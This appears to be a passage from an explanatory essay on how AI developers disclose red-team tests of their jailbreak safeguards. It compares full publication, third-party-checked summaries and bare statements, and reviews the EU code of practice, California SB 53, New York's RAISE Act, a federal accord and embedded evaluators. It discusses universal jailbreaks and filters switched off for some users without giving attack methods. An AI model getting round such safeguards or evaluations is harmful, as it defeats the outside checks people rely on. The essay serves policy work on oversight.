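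Red-teaming can't guarantee that safeguards will hold, as Spelda and Stritecky argue, but most outsiders can make decisions without a guarantee. A regulator may want to know whether a novice would need days or months to get help with a weapon, and a good test gives some evidence about that without covering every input. Spelda and Stritecky also acknowledge some evidence that filters can make jailbreaking harder.

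Their criticism applies better to how people interpret the results. "No universal jailbreak in thousands of hours" can sound like a guarantee to anyone who doesn't know how little a failed search proves, and a longer report might make that impression stronger. A company could reduce this misunderstanding by stating, next to the headline result, the strongest claim its numbers support and what evidence would disprove it.

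### Three ways to disclose a test

A company can publish everything, including prompts and transcripts. It can publish a summary and give the details to a trusted third party, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for sensitive material. Or it can state only that testing took place. The table shows what readers can check in each case, assuming the summary includes the scope, the exact counts and a statement from the third party.

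| Claim | Full publication | Summary, with details to a third party | Bare statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing took place | Readers can examine the records | The third party can confirm it | Readers have to take the company's word |
| The testers had enough skill, time and access | Readers can judge | Readers can judge | No |
| The conclusion follows from the results | Readers can redo the calculation | Readers can redo the calculation | No |
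| The graders scored the answers correctly | Subject experts can check the transcripts | The third party can check | No |
| The repairs work | Anyone can try the old attacks again | The third party can try them | No |
| The company left out no tests | Only with a plan filed in advance and access to its records | The third party can check, if it sees the plan and all records | No |

Full publication lets outsiders check the most, but it gives attackers the same material. It also makes the test unreliable for later use, because developers can then train against the prompts. Full publication is probably best for harms where the answers aren't very dangerous, or for old attacks that no longer work on any available model.

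A developer's bare statement that it tested its safeguards is almost no evidence of their strength, because a developer with weak safeguards could truthfully say the same. If the statement is false, a regulator could act on it, but outsiders would first have to find out that it was false.

For most tests of dangerous misuse, a summary combined with a third-party check seems best. Readers can still judge the scope and statistics, and they rely on the third party only for the parts that nobody should publish. Because they can't check those parts, the third party's independence is very important. The Commission's code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer would seem not to meet this definition, which could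 rule out some of the most experienced firms.

The third party also has to say what it checked. A useful confirmation would cover whether the published counts match the records, whether the testers were competent, and whether the summary leaves out anything important.

### What laws and pledges require

Lawmakers have combined these arrangements in different ways. The following table shows the position in December 2026.

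| Rule or pledge | Status | What the company discloses | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Final since July 2025; voluntary | A nearly unredacted report to the AI Office, and a public summary where necessary | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Large developers publish summaries and results of their catastrophic-risk assessments | Not required, but they must disclose whether outsiders took part |
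| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Risk management documents for the public, and disclosures and incident reports | A state regulator with broad powers |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Depends on what the companies and auditors release | An external auditor |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Made in September 2026; voluntary | Depends on the evaluators' terms | Evaluators embedded in the company |

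The EU's code covers safeguard tests in the most detail. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes risks from chemical and biological weapons and large cyberattacks. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Act's duties for general-purpose models were in force by September 2025 and describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance with them. Signing the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

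Companies that sign the code promise to make their safeguards sufficiently robust against jailbreaking. The more their judgement of the risk depends on these safeguards, the more thoroughly they must test them. Their testers must be at least as good as the relevant attackers at getting results from a model. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, which is longer than the one to two weeks the UK institute described in 2024 for a standard assessment.

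Qualified outside evaluators must also take part, unless the new model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or the company searched early and couldn't appoint anyone suitable. A company that searched and found no one only has to take the extra uncertainty into account. Companies may need this second exception often, because so few skilled testers are available.

The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report includes all relevant test results, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and the safeguards' known limits. It also explains why the company considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. Companies must update the report if those conditions arise, and at least every six months for their most capable models,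 with some exceptions. A report like this would give a competent reader most of what they need to judge a test.

The public gets only a summary, and only if and to the extent that it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Companies may remove anything from it that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Other outsiders therefore have to trust the AI Office to read the full version carefully and act on it. They would have better grounds for that trust if the AI Office regularly published which reports it had examined and whether it had asked for changes.

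California's SB 53 makes developers publish their transparency reports on their own websites, whereas the EU requires disclosures directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a system card can meet these requirements. The law may therefore change little for companies that already publish detailed cards, although it makes it harder for them to stop publishing them.

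According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a July 2025 version of the bill would also have required yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature left this requirement out of the final law. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that without strong outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group quotes the state's own expert report, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort what the public understands. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds only partial or vague alignment between the law and ten principles of AI governance.

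These critics are right about the missing check. A company that published an incomplete test report under SB 53 would probably not be caught unless an employee or an outside tester knew more. Still, a mandatory public report gives such people specific claims to contradict.

New York will have a regulator enforce similar duties. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their risk frameworks and follow them, so a company that ignores its own published testing policy would break the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department might specify what a safeguard test report must contain.

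The penalties are modest. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A large developer would probably worry more about bad publicity or losing customers who need to show that they chose a safe supplier.

The federal arrangement has no comparable legal force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, agreeing to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could add a real check on safeguard tests, but only if the audit covers those tests and outsiders learn the result.

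Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for months, could notice things that an occasional auditor would miss, such as tests that never reach the system card or filters switched off for a group of users. They may also grow close to the staff and come to share their view of the risks. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. These pledges will help outsiders most if the evaluators can choose what to examine, keep their jobs after an unwelcome finding, and publish a summary without the company's approval.

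Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade that the institute associates with "little external input".

### Whether disclosure has made a difference

No published experiment appears to have tested whether disclosure improves safeguards or outsiders' judgments of them. The case for disclosure rests on individual examples, comparisons with other industries, and the reasonable expectation that people find more errors when they have more to read.

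The best-documented improvements followed private reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed weaknesses after government testers gave them the details, and they could have done so even if nobody had published anything. These cases show that competent outside testing can help. Publication might make companies more willing to accept such testing, or quicker to act on it, but these cases don't show that it does.

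Grok's rise in F5's ranking after poor published results for Grok 4.5 is more suggestive that bad publicity led to better safeguards. But even if SpaceXAI did improve its safeguards, it may have planned the work before the publicity.

The claim that disclosure improves judgment has somewhat better support. People had better information after Reed and colleagues reanalysed Gemini's scores, and after Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filters for contractors. Neither case shows how many readers noticed, or whether anyone made a better decision.

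McCaslin and colleagues also point to medicine, the social sciences and machine learning, which they say have benefited from reporting standards and preregistration. These precedents are encouraging, but a drug stays the same after its trial, whereas AI safeguards and the methods used to attack them keep changing. The corporate scandals are even weaker evidence, because they show that concealment can do harm but not that a disclosure rule would have prevented it.

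Researchers could partly test whether disclosure gives outsiders grounds for trust. They could give some experts a short summary of a safeguard test and others the full report, then ask both groups how long an independent team would need to find a universal jailbreak. If the experts with the full report predicted the time more accurately, the extra detail would have improved their judgment, but if they were only more confident, it would have falsely reassured them. The new laws are unlikely to settle the question by themselves, because most of them cover the same few companies and there is no similar group of unregulated developers for comparison.
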